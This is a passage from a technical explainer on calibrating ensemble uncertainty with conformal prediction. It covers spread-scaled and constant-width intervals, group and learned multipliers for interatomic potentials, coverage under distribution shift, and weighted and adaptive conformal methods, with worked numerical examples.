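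Angelopoulos and Bates prefer to start from quantile regression where possible. This means training a network to predict, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome, then using the calibration set to widen or narrow the interval by the same amount at each end. Because the network estimates the ends of the interval directly, it usually gives a better starting point than a standard deviation. However, it requires further training, whereas the spread of an existing ensemble is available immediately.

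### Other corrections

The simplest alternative, constant-width conformal prediction, does not use the spread. Its score is the absolute error, and its interval is mean ± q for every input. The same proof gives it the same coverage guarantee, so it is the natural baseline for any method that uses disagreement. It also works with a single network.

Another option is to multiply every spread by one factor c and then use ordinary Gaussian intervals. The c that maximises the Gaussian likelihood of the calibration data is the root-mean-square score:

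$$c^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i-\bar\mu_i}{\text{spread}_i}\right)^2.$$

The single factor c then sets the intervals at every level. This works if the errors divided by the spread are Gaussian with the same variance everywhere, but it doesn't guarantee coverage. If the outcome again behaves like a sixth member and calibration data are unlimited, c is 1.55, and the nominal 50%, 90% and 99% intervals contain 61%, 92% and 98% of outcomes. The factor is also sensitive to extreme scores. Raising the largest of 19 scores to 50 makes c at least 11.5, but doesn't change q if q is the 18th smallest score.

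Quantile recalibration corrects a whole predicted distribution, such as a Gaussian centred on the ensemble's mean with the spread as its standard deviation. For each calibration example, it finds the predicted percentile at which the outcome fell. If only 5% of outcomes fell below the predicted 30th percentile, the method relabels that point as the 5th percentile. Doing this at every percentile corrects all levels together and allows for errors that are larger in one direction than the other.

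Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, show that quantile recalibration is a special case of conformal prediction. For a Gaussian built from the spread, an outcome's predicted percentile rises with its signed score (its signed error divided by the spread), so both put the calibration examples in the same order. Converting the k-th smallest percentile back to an outcome therefore gives the mean plus the spread times the k-th smallest signed score. The Gaussian shape cancels out, so it doesn't need to be correct.

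| Correction | Does the width vary with the input? | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | No | Exchangeable examples | Average coverage at the chosen level |
| Conformal, scaled by the spread | Yes | Exchangeable examples | Average coverage at the chosen level |
| One factor for every spread | Yes | Errors divided by the spread are Gaussian, with the same variance everywhere | None |
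| Quantile recalibration | Yes, if the predicted distribution does | Exchangeable examples | Average coverage at every level, apart from rounding |

Dheur and Ben Taieb compared corrections on 57 tabular data sets, using single networks that predict a distribution or its quantiles. Corrections made after training gave the best calibration, which they attribute to the conformal guarantee. Adding a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss gave a better balance between calibration and narrow predictions.

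### Ten data sets before and after correction

*Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* by Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) gives the full results of the ten-data-set comparison mentioned earlier. The deep ensembles' raw intervals come from the total predictive variance, which includes the learned noise. The dropout ensembles use only the differences between 50 predictions, so they are a better test of spread alone. The target coverage was 90%. For the corrected versions, the team trained on half the training data and calibrated on the other half.

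Before correction, average coverage across the ten data sets ranged from 88% to 99.5% for the deep ensembles and from 31% to 96% for the dropout ensembles. After correction, it ranged from 89% to 91% for the deep ensembles and from 90% to 91% for the dropout ensembles. The table gives the results for six of the data sets, with widths in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Data set | Deep ensemble, raw coverage | Deep ensemble, width before and after | Dropout, raw coverage | Dropout, width before and after | Constant width, one network |
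|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 93% | 1.19, 1.32 | 58% | 0.53, 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Naval propulsion | 99.5% | 1.92, 1.51 | 96% | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Power plant output | 94% | 0.82, 0.73 | 35% | 0.20, 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Simulated robot arm | 95% | 1.03, 1.62 | 67% | 0.53, 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Crime rates | 94% | 1.85, 1.65 | 55% | 0.66, 1.81 | 2.02 |
| Pupils' test scores | 90% | 2.96, 3.03 | 31% | 0.75, 3.10 | 3.10 |

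The deep ensembles needed little correction because they had learned to estimate the noise in the data. The dropout spread was usually far too small, as in the song experiment. On the pupils' test scores, the corrected intervals were about four times as wide as the raw ones.

The corrected intervals had the right coverage but were too wide to be informative. The middle 90% of the pupils' scores spans 3.24 standard deviations, so intervals about 3.1 standard deviations wide are barely narrower than one made without any inputs. On the naval data, the corrected deep ensemble had 90% coverage, but its intervals were four times as wide as the constant-width ones. Its predictions, which the choice of q doesn't affect, were also much worse, explaining 74% of the variance in the outcome against 99% for the single network.

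Setting aside calibration data leaves less data for training. On the concrete data, the corrected deep ensemble had wider intervals than the raw one but covered fewer outcomes (89% against 93%), because halving the training data had made its predictions less accurate. For the robot arm, the share of variance explained fell from 93% to 70%. When Dewolf and colleagues kept three quarters of the data for training instead of half, the intervals became 7% narrower on average with no significant change in coverage. They also tried training and calibrating on the same full data set, but coverage dropped sharply for some models because errors on training examples are smaller than errors on new ones.

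The two very skewed data sets record how many comments Facebook and blog posts received. On these, the deep ensembles' raw intervals contained 96% of outcomes but were about a hundred times as wide as those of other methods. Conformal correction lowered coverage to 90% but left the average width so large that Dewolf and colleagues excluded it from their tables. A few inputs with enormous learned variances could explain this, since they would dominate the average width but hardly affect q. The dropout ensembles, which have no learned variance, had corrected widths of only 0.41 and 0.44.

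### Separate factors for noise and model uncertainty

A single q scales every part of the uncertainty equally, but a learned noise estimate may be about right while the disagreement is much too small. Suppose an interval's half-width is the sum of a noise part and a disagreement part. Two inputs both have a noise part of 1, which is correct, and disagreement parts of 0.1 and 0.5, which should be five times as large. Their half-widths are then 1.1 and 1.5 but should be 1.5 and 3.5. Multiplying both by about 1.36 corrects the first but widens the second to only about 2.05.

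Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, use two factors instead:

$$\text{half-width}=\gamma_1\times\text{noise estimate}+\gamma_2\times\text{disagreement}.$$

The method tries thousands of values for the ratio λ = γ₂/γ₁. For each ratio, it finds the γ₁ that gives the required coverage, as in ordinary conformal prediction. It then keeps the ratio whose intervals have the lowest quantile loss, a score that penalises both width and misses.

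One test combined disagreement from deep ensembles with a noise estimate from a network trained to predict quantiles, using 95% intervals on 17 data sets. The combined intervals were on average 28% narrower than conformal intervals from the deep ensemble alone, and 13% narrower than those from the noise estimate alone. These figures compare widths after adjusting every method to the same coverage on the test data, so the narrower intervals don't cover fewer outcomes.

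In their main experiments, Azizi and colleagues used ensembles of other models, mostly based on decision trees. Intervals from disagreement alone were 17.5% wider than CLEAR's, and those from a standard noise estimate were 28.3% wider. But intervals from a better noise estimate, trained on the errors of the ensemble's prediction, were only 3% wider. Most of the improvement over standard quantile regression therefore came from the better noise estimate, and adding disagreement narrowed the intervals only slightly on average. Disagreement had a larger effect on the quantile loss, which was 9.4% higher without it.

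For house prices in Ames, Iowa, the ratio of scaled disagreement to scaled noise changed with the data. It was 0.03 when the models were given only two features of each house, 7.7 with all the features, and 250 with all the features but only 20% of the training data. This makes sense, since missing features add noise and missing data add model uncertainty. The ratio of 250 is less reliable because the chosen λ was 100, the largest value tested. A large ratio also doesn't prove that noise is unimportant, because disagreement may be large at the same inputs where noise is large.

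The main version of CLEAR uses the same examples to choose λ and γ₁, so the simple proof above doesn't apply. A modified version that uses separate examples for each does have a coverage guarantee. Azizi and colleagues also warn that fitting two factors could overfit a calibration set of fewer than about 150 examples.

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to classifiers. It works on the logits, which are the numbers that a network converts into class probabilities with the softmax function. If f_m is the vector of logits from member m and f̄ is the average over the members, the corrected probabilities are

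$$\bar p=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f+c_2\,(f_m-\bar f)}{c_1}\right).$$

The factor c₁ is an ordinary temperature shared by all the members. The factor c₂ moves their logits further apart or closer together without changing their average. The method fits both factors by minimising the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples.

Suppose two members judge whether a picture shows a cat and give log-odds of 1 and 3. Their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95, which average 0.84. Setting c₂ = 3 changes the log-odds to −1 and 5, and the average probability falls to 0.63. If both members had given log-odds of 2, the average would be 0.88 for any c₂. So c₂ lowers confidence only where the members disagree, while a temperature changes confidence in both cases. Adjusting c₂ helps with ensembles that are underconfident on familiar inputs but overconfident on unfamiliar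 ones.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text-classification tasks, using the saved predictions of language models that other researchers had fine-tuned. Compared with existing corrections, it reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15%. It also reduced the number of classes a prediction set needed for a fixed coverage, usually 99%, by up to 20%. On most data sets, five models corrected with two factors did better than 50 corrected with one temperature. JUCAL chooses its factors by likelihood, so unlike a conformal method, it doesn't guarantee coverage.

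### When dividing by the spread helps

Conformal intervals have the same coverage guarantee with or without the spread, but using the spread can make them wider for inputs where the prediction is less certain and narrower where it is more certain. Whether this also makes the intervals narrower on average depends on how much the true uncertainty varies across inputs and how precisely the spread measures it.

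Suppose errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half. Constant-width 90% intervals extend 3.85 to each side of the prediction. They contain nearly all outcomes in the first half but only 80% in the second. If the ensemble's spread were exactly proportional to the true standard deviation, intervals scaled by it would have half-widths of 1.64 and 4.93 and cover 90% of outcomes in each half. Their average half-width would be 3.29, which is 15% smaller than with constant-width intervals.

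The spread of five members also varies by chance. If it is proportional to the true standard deviation only on average, and varies as much as expected for five Gaussian members, the average half-width rises to 4.01. This is 4% more than with constant-width intervals, even though the true uncertainty differs threefold between the two halves. Coverage is still 90% in each half, so using the spread improves the intervals but doesn't make them narrower. If the true uncertainty were the same everywhere, dividing by such a spread would make the intervals 22% wider on average with no benefit.

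Dewolf and colleagues' results are consistent with a small gain from dividing by the spread. Across the ten data sets, the corrected dropout intervals were narrower than the constant-width ones on six and wider on four, and about 4% narrower on average. This is only an indirect test, however. For methods that already produce intervals, they describe adding the same amount at both ends instead of multiplying the width. If they used that correction here, the dropout intervals would have been close to constant width on data sets where the raw spread was very small, such as the power plant data.

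In the shallow ensembles of Schäfer and colleagues, when the spread came only from chance differences between the heads, it performed worse than a constant uncertainty estimate, even after rescaling.

Good coverage doesn't show that disagreement helped, because constant-width conformal intervals would have the same coverage guarantee. Pathik (2026), in *Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data*, predicts how fast molten salt corrodes metals by averaging four models based on decision trees, and describes the conformal intervals as well calibrated. The models predict the logarithm of one plus the corrosion rate, and a constant-width interval on that scale becomes wider at higher predicted rates when converted back. A simple transformation can therefore make widths vary with the input, even without an ensemble.

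The quantum ensemble results also don't show whether the widest intervals had the largest errors. In one test of an eight-member ensemble, the widest interval was 16 times the average width and coverage was 92%, but neither figure relates interval width to error.

A developer can test whether scaling by the spread helps a particular ensemble by building scaled and constant-width intervals from the same calibration set and comparing their interval scores on separate labelled data. Choosing the better method on the calibration set itself would weaken the coverage guarantee. If the scaled intervals don't score better, a single network with constant-width intervals gives the same coverage guarantee for a fifth of the computation.

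## What conformal correction leaves unrepaired

Split conformal prediction multiplies the ensemble's spread by the same number for every input. This corrects average coverage, but the intervals can still be too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

Suppose an ensemble predicts the prices of houses, half of them city flats and half farmhouses. The spread is £10,000 for every house, but the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of £20,000 for flats and £39,300 for farmhouses. With plenty of calibration data, the multiplier q for 90% intervals is 5.15, so every interval extends £51,500 either side of the prediction. That is 2.58 standard deviations for a flat and 1.31 for a farmhouse. The intervals therefore contain the true price for 99% of flats and 81% of farmhouses, which averages to 90%.

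Before the correction, intervals of 1.645 spreads would have contained the price of 59% of flats and 32% of farmhouses. The correction raises both figures but doesn't remove the difference. Intervals for flats are now 57% wider than they need to be, while intervals for farmhouses are 20% too narrow and contain the price 81% of the time instead of the stated 90%. Farmhouses account for 19 of every 20 misses.

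The 90% coverage is marginal, meaning that it is an average over all inputs. Conditional coverage is the coverage at one input or in one group of inputs. A single q would give 90% coverage for both farmhouses and flats if the spread were about twice as large for farmhouses as for flats, so conditional coverage still depends on how well the raw spread follows the true size of the errors.

### Coverage at every input

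No method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, and still give useful intervals. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors*, and Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, proved this. If the inputs are continuous, so that no input repeats exactly, any method with such a guarantee must give intervals of infinite expected width.

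The reason is that a finite calibration set can't rule out highly unpredictable outcomes in a small enough region. Suppose that one house in a million falls within a narrow range of sizes and locations where prices are highly unpredictable. A calibration set of 1,000 houses would almost certainly contain none of them, so the method would give the same interval there as if prices were ordinary. But the guarantee has to hold for this distribution too, however much those prices vary, and no finite interval is wide enough for every possibility.

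A weaker guarantee is possible for every group above a certain size. If the intervals miss 1% of all outcomes, they can't miss more than 10% in any group that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs, even if every miss falls in that group. So 99% intervals have at least 90% coverage in all such groups, but with Gaussian errors they are 57% wider than 90% intervals. Barber and colleagues showed that no method can do much better without further assumptions.

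### A separate multiplier for each group

If the developer can name the important groups in advance, they can compute a separate q for each group from its own calibration examples. The conformal proof then applies within each group. For the houses, q would be 3.29 for flats and 6.46 for farmhouses. Coverage would be 90% for both, and the intervals would be 5% narrower on average. Singh's separate multipliers for each prediction horizon in the robot simulator worked the same way.

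The developer must define the groups using information known at the time of the prediction and without looking at the calibration errors. The original problem can recur within each group, for instance if errors are larger for derelict farmhouses than for restored ones.

Splitting the calibration set also leaves fewer examples for each multiplier. If 1,000 examples fall evenly into 20 groups, each q is computed from 50. The long-run coverage of a nominal 90% interval would then be between 81% and 97% in about 19 of the 20 groups, and outside that range in the other. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* describes this problem in aircraft design, where engineers want an error estimate for each region of the aircraft but have few examples from some regions. It proposes a guarantee about the coverage of the particular predictor in use, instead of the average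 over possible calibration sets. This guarantee requires wider intervals. For a 95% chance that coverage is at least 90%, q must be the 49th smallest of the 50 scores instead of the 46th.

### Multipliers that depend on an atom's surroundings

Two studies of interatomic potentials went further and let each atom's multiplier depend on the atoms around it. Errors in predicted forces differ greatly between, say, an atom inside a perfect crystal and one beside a defect, so a single multiplier fits poorly.

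Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, worked with MACE-MP-0b3, a pretrained general-purpose potential. Their raw uncertainty came from one network instead of an ensemble. It is large when forcing the prediction to a different value would hardly increase the training loss. They compared three corrections:

- one conformal multiplier for all atoms, chosen to cover half of the errors
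- a separate multiplier for each group of similar surroundings
- a small neural network that reads a description of the surroundings and outputs a multiplier.

On lithium chloride, with a tenth of the configurations (arrangements of atoms) as calibration data, the raw uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.386 with the force error. Applying one multiplier left the correlation unchanged, because rescaling keeps the order. Using four groups raised it to 0.420, and the small network raised it to 0.589. Ho and colleagues call the unchanged order a key limitation of ordinary conformal prediction. It is a limitation for anyone who wants to find the atoms with the largest force errors, but conformal prediction guarantees only coverage.

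That guarantee is lost with the small network. Ho and colleagues trained it to bring the scaled uncertainty close to the observed error, giving large errors extra weight. They say that practitioners may prefer better uncertainty estimates overall to exact coverage. Its intervals were the best calibrated in their test on a set of 2,000 molecules, but they show coverage only as curves. The improvement was modest on two large public data sets whose calibration and test structures were very similar.

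Kermode kept the conformal step in the November 2026 silicon study, whose failure on crystal defects came up earlier. The jackknife gives each atom a covariance matrix for the three components of its force, so the uncertainty region is an ellipsoid. Kermode held out a fifth of the training configurations to find one multiplier for all the ellipsoids, targeting 90% coverage. On 248 test configurations, the ellipsoids contained 87% of the true forces for the smaller potential (223 coefficients) and 90% for the larger one (5,476).

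Coverage varied much more across types of structure. In the table, "learned" means a multiplier that depends on the atom's surroundings. Kermode fitted it on half of the held-out configurations and used the other half to set a final conformal multiplier.

| Structure | Test atoms (configurations) | Smaller potential, one multiplier | Smaller, learned | Larger potential, one multiplier | Larger, learned |
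|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amorphous | 3,304 (16) | 83% | 80% | 99% | 93% |
| Crystal with a missing atom | 2,691 (21) | 82% | 88% | 78% | 85% |
| Crystal with an extra atom | 2,543 (12) | 80% | 86% | 83% | 89% |
| Diamond crystal | 2,144 (49) | 94% | 91% | 86% | 90% |
| Liquid | 576 (8) | 96% | 92% | 100% | 94% |

Conformal correction can achieve the right coverage overall while leaving some groups undercovered. For the larger interatomic potential, overall coverage matched the 90% target exactly, but prediction regions for atoms near a missing atom failed to contain the true value more than twice as often as they should. A learned multiplier reduced the typical gap between each structure type's coverage and 90%. The gap fell from 7.2 to 4.4 percentage points for the smaller potential and from 8.7 to 4.1 for the larger one.

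The smaller potential's shortfall, 87% instead of 90%, has a different cause. Kermode computed the calibration scores with a potential trained on 1,782 configurations, then retrained on all 2,227 for the final version. The conformal proof doesn't cover a model that changes after calibration, so Kermode estimated a factor to adjust the scores for the retrained potential. This worked for the larger potential. For the smaller one, the estimate had the wrong sign, so the preset rule applied no adjustment, which left the multiplier about 7% too small.

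Kermode also compared the jackknife with a Bayesian posterior with its own single conformal multiplier. The posterior's nominal 90% regions contained only 72% of the forces for the smaller potential and 60% for the larger one. This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, because Kermode chose the multiplier to cover 68% of individual energies, force components and stresses pooled together. Converting it to 90% regions in three dimensions relied on assuming a Gaussian distribution. Part of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from how Kermode set the multipliers, although Kermode attributes the posterior's failure mainly to its shape, which describes label noise instead of the model's limits.

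Without any multiplier, the jackknife regions contained almost none of the forces. So calibration was essential, even though it left the coverage uneven.

### Atoms in one configuration

An interatomic potential's force errors within a configuration are related, so the 64 errors from a configuration of 64 atoms provide less calibration data than 64 independent errors would. Neighbouring atoms exert forces on one another and share much of their surroundings, and if a configuration is unlike the training data, the potential may predict inaccurate forces on many of its atoms at once.

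The formula for the effective number of ensemble members also gives a rough effective number of calibration examples. Suppose there are 50 configurations with 64 atoms each, and a correlation of 0.2 between whether two atoms in the same configuration fall outside their regions. The 3,200 atoms are then worth about

$$\frac{3{,}200}{1+63\times 0.2}\approx 235$$

independent ones. With 3,200 independent scores, long-run coverage would usually be within 1 percentage point of 90%. With 235, it would usually be within 4.

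Ho and colleagues found that their calibration stopped improving after about 25 to 50 molecules, and they attributed this to the large number of atoms in each. That explanation can hold only to the extent that errors differ between atoms in the same molecule. The same caution applies to Kermode's table, where the figures for a crystal with an extra atom come from 2,543 atoms but only 12 configurations.

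The conformal proof assumes exchangeable scores, but atoms from the same configuration are not exchangeable with an atom from a new one. If whole configurations are exchangeable, a developer can recover the exact guarantee by drawing one atom at random from each calibration configuration, though this leaves only one score per configuration. Using all the atoms gives a steadier q but only an approximate guarantee, as with the points on a curve in the quantum ensembles.

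The multiplier also depends on how much weight each atom gets. When Kermode gave every configuration the same total weight, the multiplier was about 12% smaller, and coverage fell to 82% for the smaller potential and 84% for the larger one. This happened because the silicon data contain many small configurations that the potentials predict well, and these dominated the calculation. A multiplier that is right for an average configuration can be wrong for an average atom, so anyone reporting coverage should say which unit it averages over.

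### The raw spread on unfamiliar inputs

Uneven coverage becomes a larger problem when the mix of inputs changes. If farmhouses rise from half of the houses to 80%, coverage with the single multiplier falls from 90% to 85%, even though the houses themselves have not changed. This distribution shift is mild; in more severe ones, the new inputs are unlike anything in the training or calibration data.

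*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), the standard early study of uncertainty under shift, tested classifiers on images, text and advertising data. Calibration got worse as the shift increased, whatever the method. Temperature scaling fitted on unshifted data worked well on similar data but fell behind other methods as the shift grew. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, which did much to make them the standard baseline, but they also deteriorated.

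For regression, Kurniawan and colleagues tested whether the raw spread grows as much as the error when inputs become less familiar. They trained neural network potentials on snapshots of diamond, graphite and graphene at ordinary and high temperatures, and built deep, bootstrap, dropout and snapshot ensembles of 100 models each. On held-out data, the average spread was of the same order as the average error for all but the bootstrap ensemble, whose spread was narrow for forces but had the strongest correlation with the error.

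The team then stretched and compressed each crystal and compared the predicted energies with DFT calculations. This is a clean test because the distance from the training data increases steadily along one axis. At first the ensemble's spread rose with the error, though more slowly. Further out it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble and all three materials, although it took changes of up to 20% in atomic spacing to see it in graphene and graphite. For diamond, most DFT energies lay more than one spread from the prediction even within a 10% change. SchNet, a more modern graph neural network, was also overconfident, and in some cases its spread levelled off too.

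The cause is unclear. Each network's units have a maximum and a minimum output, and Kurniawan and colleagues suspected that extreme inputs push the units to these limits, where further changes in the input have little effect. The last layer's outputs were at their limits in strongly compressed graphene, but they were also there near the crystal's normal spacing, well inside the training data, so this can't be the whole explanation.

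A small spread on an unfamiliar input may therefore mean that the prediction is accurate, or that the input is so far from the data that the spread no longer tracks the error. Kurniawan and colleagues left the spread uncorrected, but a conformal multiplier would not have distinguished the two cases, because it scales every spread by the same constant. If the spread falls as the error grows, the corrected intervals narrow too.

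### Corrected intervals on shifted images

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested prediction intervals after conformal correction. They trained networks to predict a number from an image on 12 data sets, two of which had no distribution shift. They compared five ways of constructing intervals: a constant width around a single network's prediction, the spread of five networks' predictions, a learned variance, five networks with learned variances, and quantile regression. Five more methods added a rule for refusing to predict on unfamiliar images.

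All the methods went through the same conformal step, which adds a constant to both ends of each interval so that exactly 90% of outcomes in the validation data fall inside. The table gives coverage on the test data for the methods that predict on every image.

| Prediction | Change between calibration and test | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells in synthetic images | None | Close to 90% |
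| Number of cells in synthetic images | From 50–150 cells to 1–200 | 59% for five networks with learned variances |
| Wealth of an area, from satellite images | Different African countries | 82–89% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Different scans, split at random | 82–89% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | From contracted to filled hearts | 60–80% |
| Size of a skin lesion | From Austria to Australia | 82% at best |
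| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Different hospitals and staining | 55–70% for most methods |
| Area of buildings, from the air | From two American cities to rural Austria | 81% at best |

No method reached 90% coverage on any of the six real data sets. Coverage also fell step by step as Gustafsson and colleagues increased the shift in the synthetic images. These results don't contradict the conformal guarantee, which assumes that calibration and test examples are exchangeable. But a method keeps its name and its 90% label when that assumption fails, and the researchers warn that the guarantee can give a false sense of security.

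The 59% average also understates how badly coverage failed on images with cell counts outside the training range. About half of the test images in that experiment had counts inside the range. If coverage stayed at 90% for those, it was only about 28% for the rest.

Averaged over the real data sets in this benchmark, the two ensembles had the smallest coverage errors, and their predictions were among the most accurate. But the benchmark provides little evidence about scaling by the spread, because the correction added a constant instead of multiplying the spread.

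Withholding some predictions helped only in simple cases. One rule withheld a prediction when the network's internal features for a new image were too unusual compared with those of the training images. For a single network with a learned variance, this raised coverage on the shifted cell counts from 54% to 89%, but it withheld predictions for almost half of the images. On the heart images, it withheld predictions for 29% and raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. Withholding predictions for the images on which the five networks disagreed most worked less well than the feature rule in most cases.

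### Silicon structures left out of training

Corrected intervals sometimes stay close to their target coverage under distribution shift. Kermode removed all cracks and screw dislocations (faults where layers of the crystal spiral around a line) from the training and calibration data, then retrained both silicon potentials. With one multiplier, 86% of the true forces in the left-out structures, which contain 6,056 atoms, lay inside their 90% regions for the smaller potential and 93% for the larger one.

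| Potential and multiplier | (110) crack | (111) crack | Screw dislocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, one for all atoms | 95% | 91% | 77% |
| Smaller, learned | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Larger, one for all atoms | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| Larger, learned | 93% | 88% | 84% |

The single multiplier did well here because the jackknife regions grow as an atom's surroundings become less like the training data. The spread in the stretched carbon crystals stopped growing in this way. Regions from the Bayesian posterior, scaled by their own multiplier, contained only 58% and 46% of the left-out forces, so the quality of the raw uncertainty mattered more than the correction under shift.

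The learned multiplier had made coverage more even on familiar structures, but it did not improve coverage on the new ones and made it worse for the larger potential. Kermode's explanation is that it narrows the regions for surroundings where the potential usually predicts well, such as a nearly perfect crystal. Atoms around a dislocation can have similar surroundings but larger errors. A single multiplier avoids this problem because it scales every region equally.

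Ho and colleagues reported a more favourable result. They calibrated their small network on catalyst surfaces without platinum and tested it on surfaces with platinum, where the linear correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.347 to 0.677. Kermode notes that the two results are compatible, because a learned multiplier can improve the ranking of errors and still give regions that are too small. Anyone who needs intervals should therefore test coverage on structures left out of the calibration.

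Using a separate multiplier for each group of atoms didn't solve the problem either. Kermode tried eight groups based on how distorted an atom's nearest surroundings were and how many neighbours it had. On the left-out silicon structures, this changed coverage by at most 2 percentage points, and the smaller potential still covered only 79% of forces around screw dislocations. On a metal alloy, the same groups gave 89% to 94% coverage on left-out cracks and dislocations, but that test didn't compare them with a single multiplier.

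### Correcting for a known shift

If the shift is known, the calibration can take it into account. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example a weight w(x), which is how much more common its input is in the new data than in the old. Example i then counts for a share

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x_{\text{new}})}$$

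of the total, and q is the smallest score at which the shares of all scores up to that point add up to 90%. The new input's own share counts as an infinitely large score.

Suppose again that farmhouses rise from 50% to 80% of the houses. Weighting each farmhouse in the calibration set by 1.6 and each flat by 0.4 raises the multiplier from 5.15 to about 6.04, which brings average coverage back to 90%. Coverage is still uneven, at 99.7% for flats and 88% for farmhouses, because weighting corrects only the average.

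The method needs three things. It needs the weights, which a developer can estimate without any new labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It needs the relation between input and outcome to stay the same, so it fails if farmhouse prices themselves become harder to predict. And it needs the new inputs to occur in the calibration data. If farmhouses made up 1% of the calibration set and 50% of the new houses, 1,000 calibration examples would be only about as informative as 40 examples drawn from the new houses. If a kind of input never occurs in the calibration data, such as images with 200 cells when the calibration images stop at 150, the correct intervals would be infinitely wide, but the estimated weights may be finite and so hide the problem.

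### Updating as outcomes arrive

Adaptive conformal methods drop these assumptions but need a steady supply of outcomes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the target miss rate after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, α is the desired miss rate, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, every miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and every hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits balance one miss, so the overall rate settles at one miss in ten.

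"Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" proves a bound on the miss rate without any assumption about the data. If the working miss rate starts at α = 0.1 and is updated with step size γ, the share of misses over T predictions differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT), which is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 predictions with γ = 0.05. The bound applies only to the average over time, so intervals that are too wide in quiet periods can offset misses in turbulent ones. Coverage can also be poor just after a sudden shift, because the method corrects for the shift only after its intervals miss. After a run of misses, the working rate can fall below zero, and the method then gives an infinite interval.

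Such updating suits a daily temperature forecast, where the outcome is known the next day. It is of little use for a single decision, or for a simulation in which each true value takes a lot of computation.

In those cases, a small labelled sample from the new conditions can at least show whether the old intervals still work. If coverage is still 90%, the intervals should miss about 10 of 100 randomly chosen new examples, and the chance of missing 17 or more is about 2%. At the 59% coverage of the shifted cell images, they would miss about 41. The same examples can then serve as a new calibration set for as long as the new conditions last.
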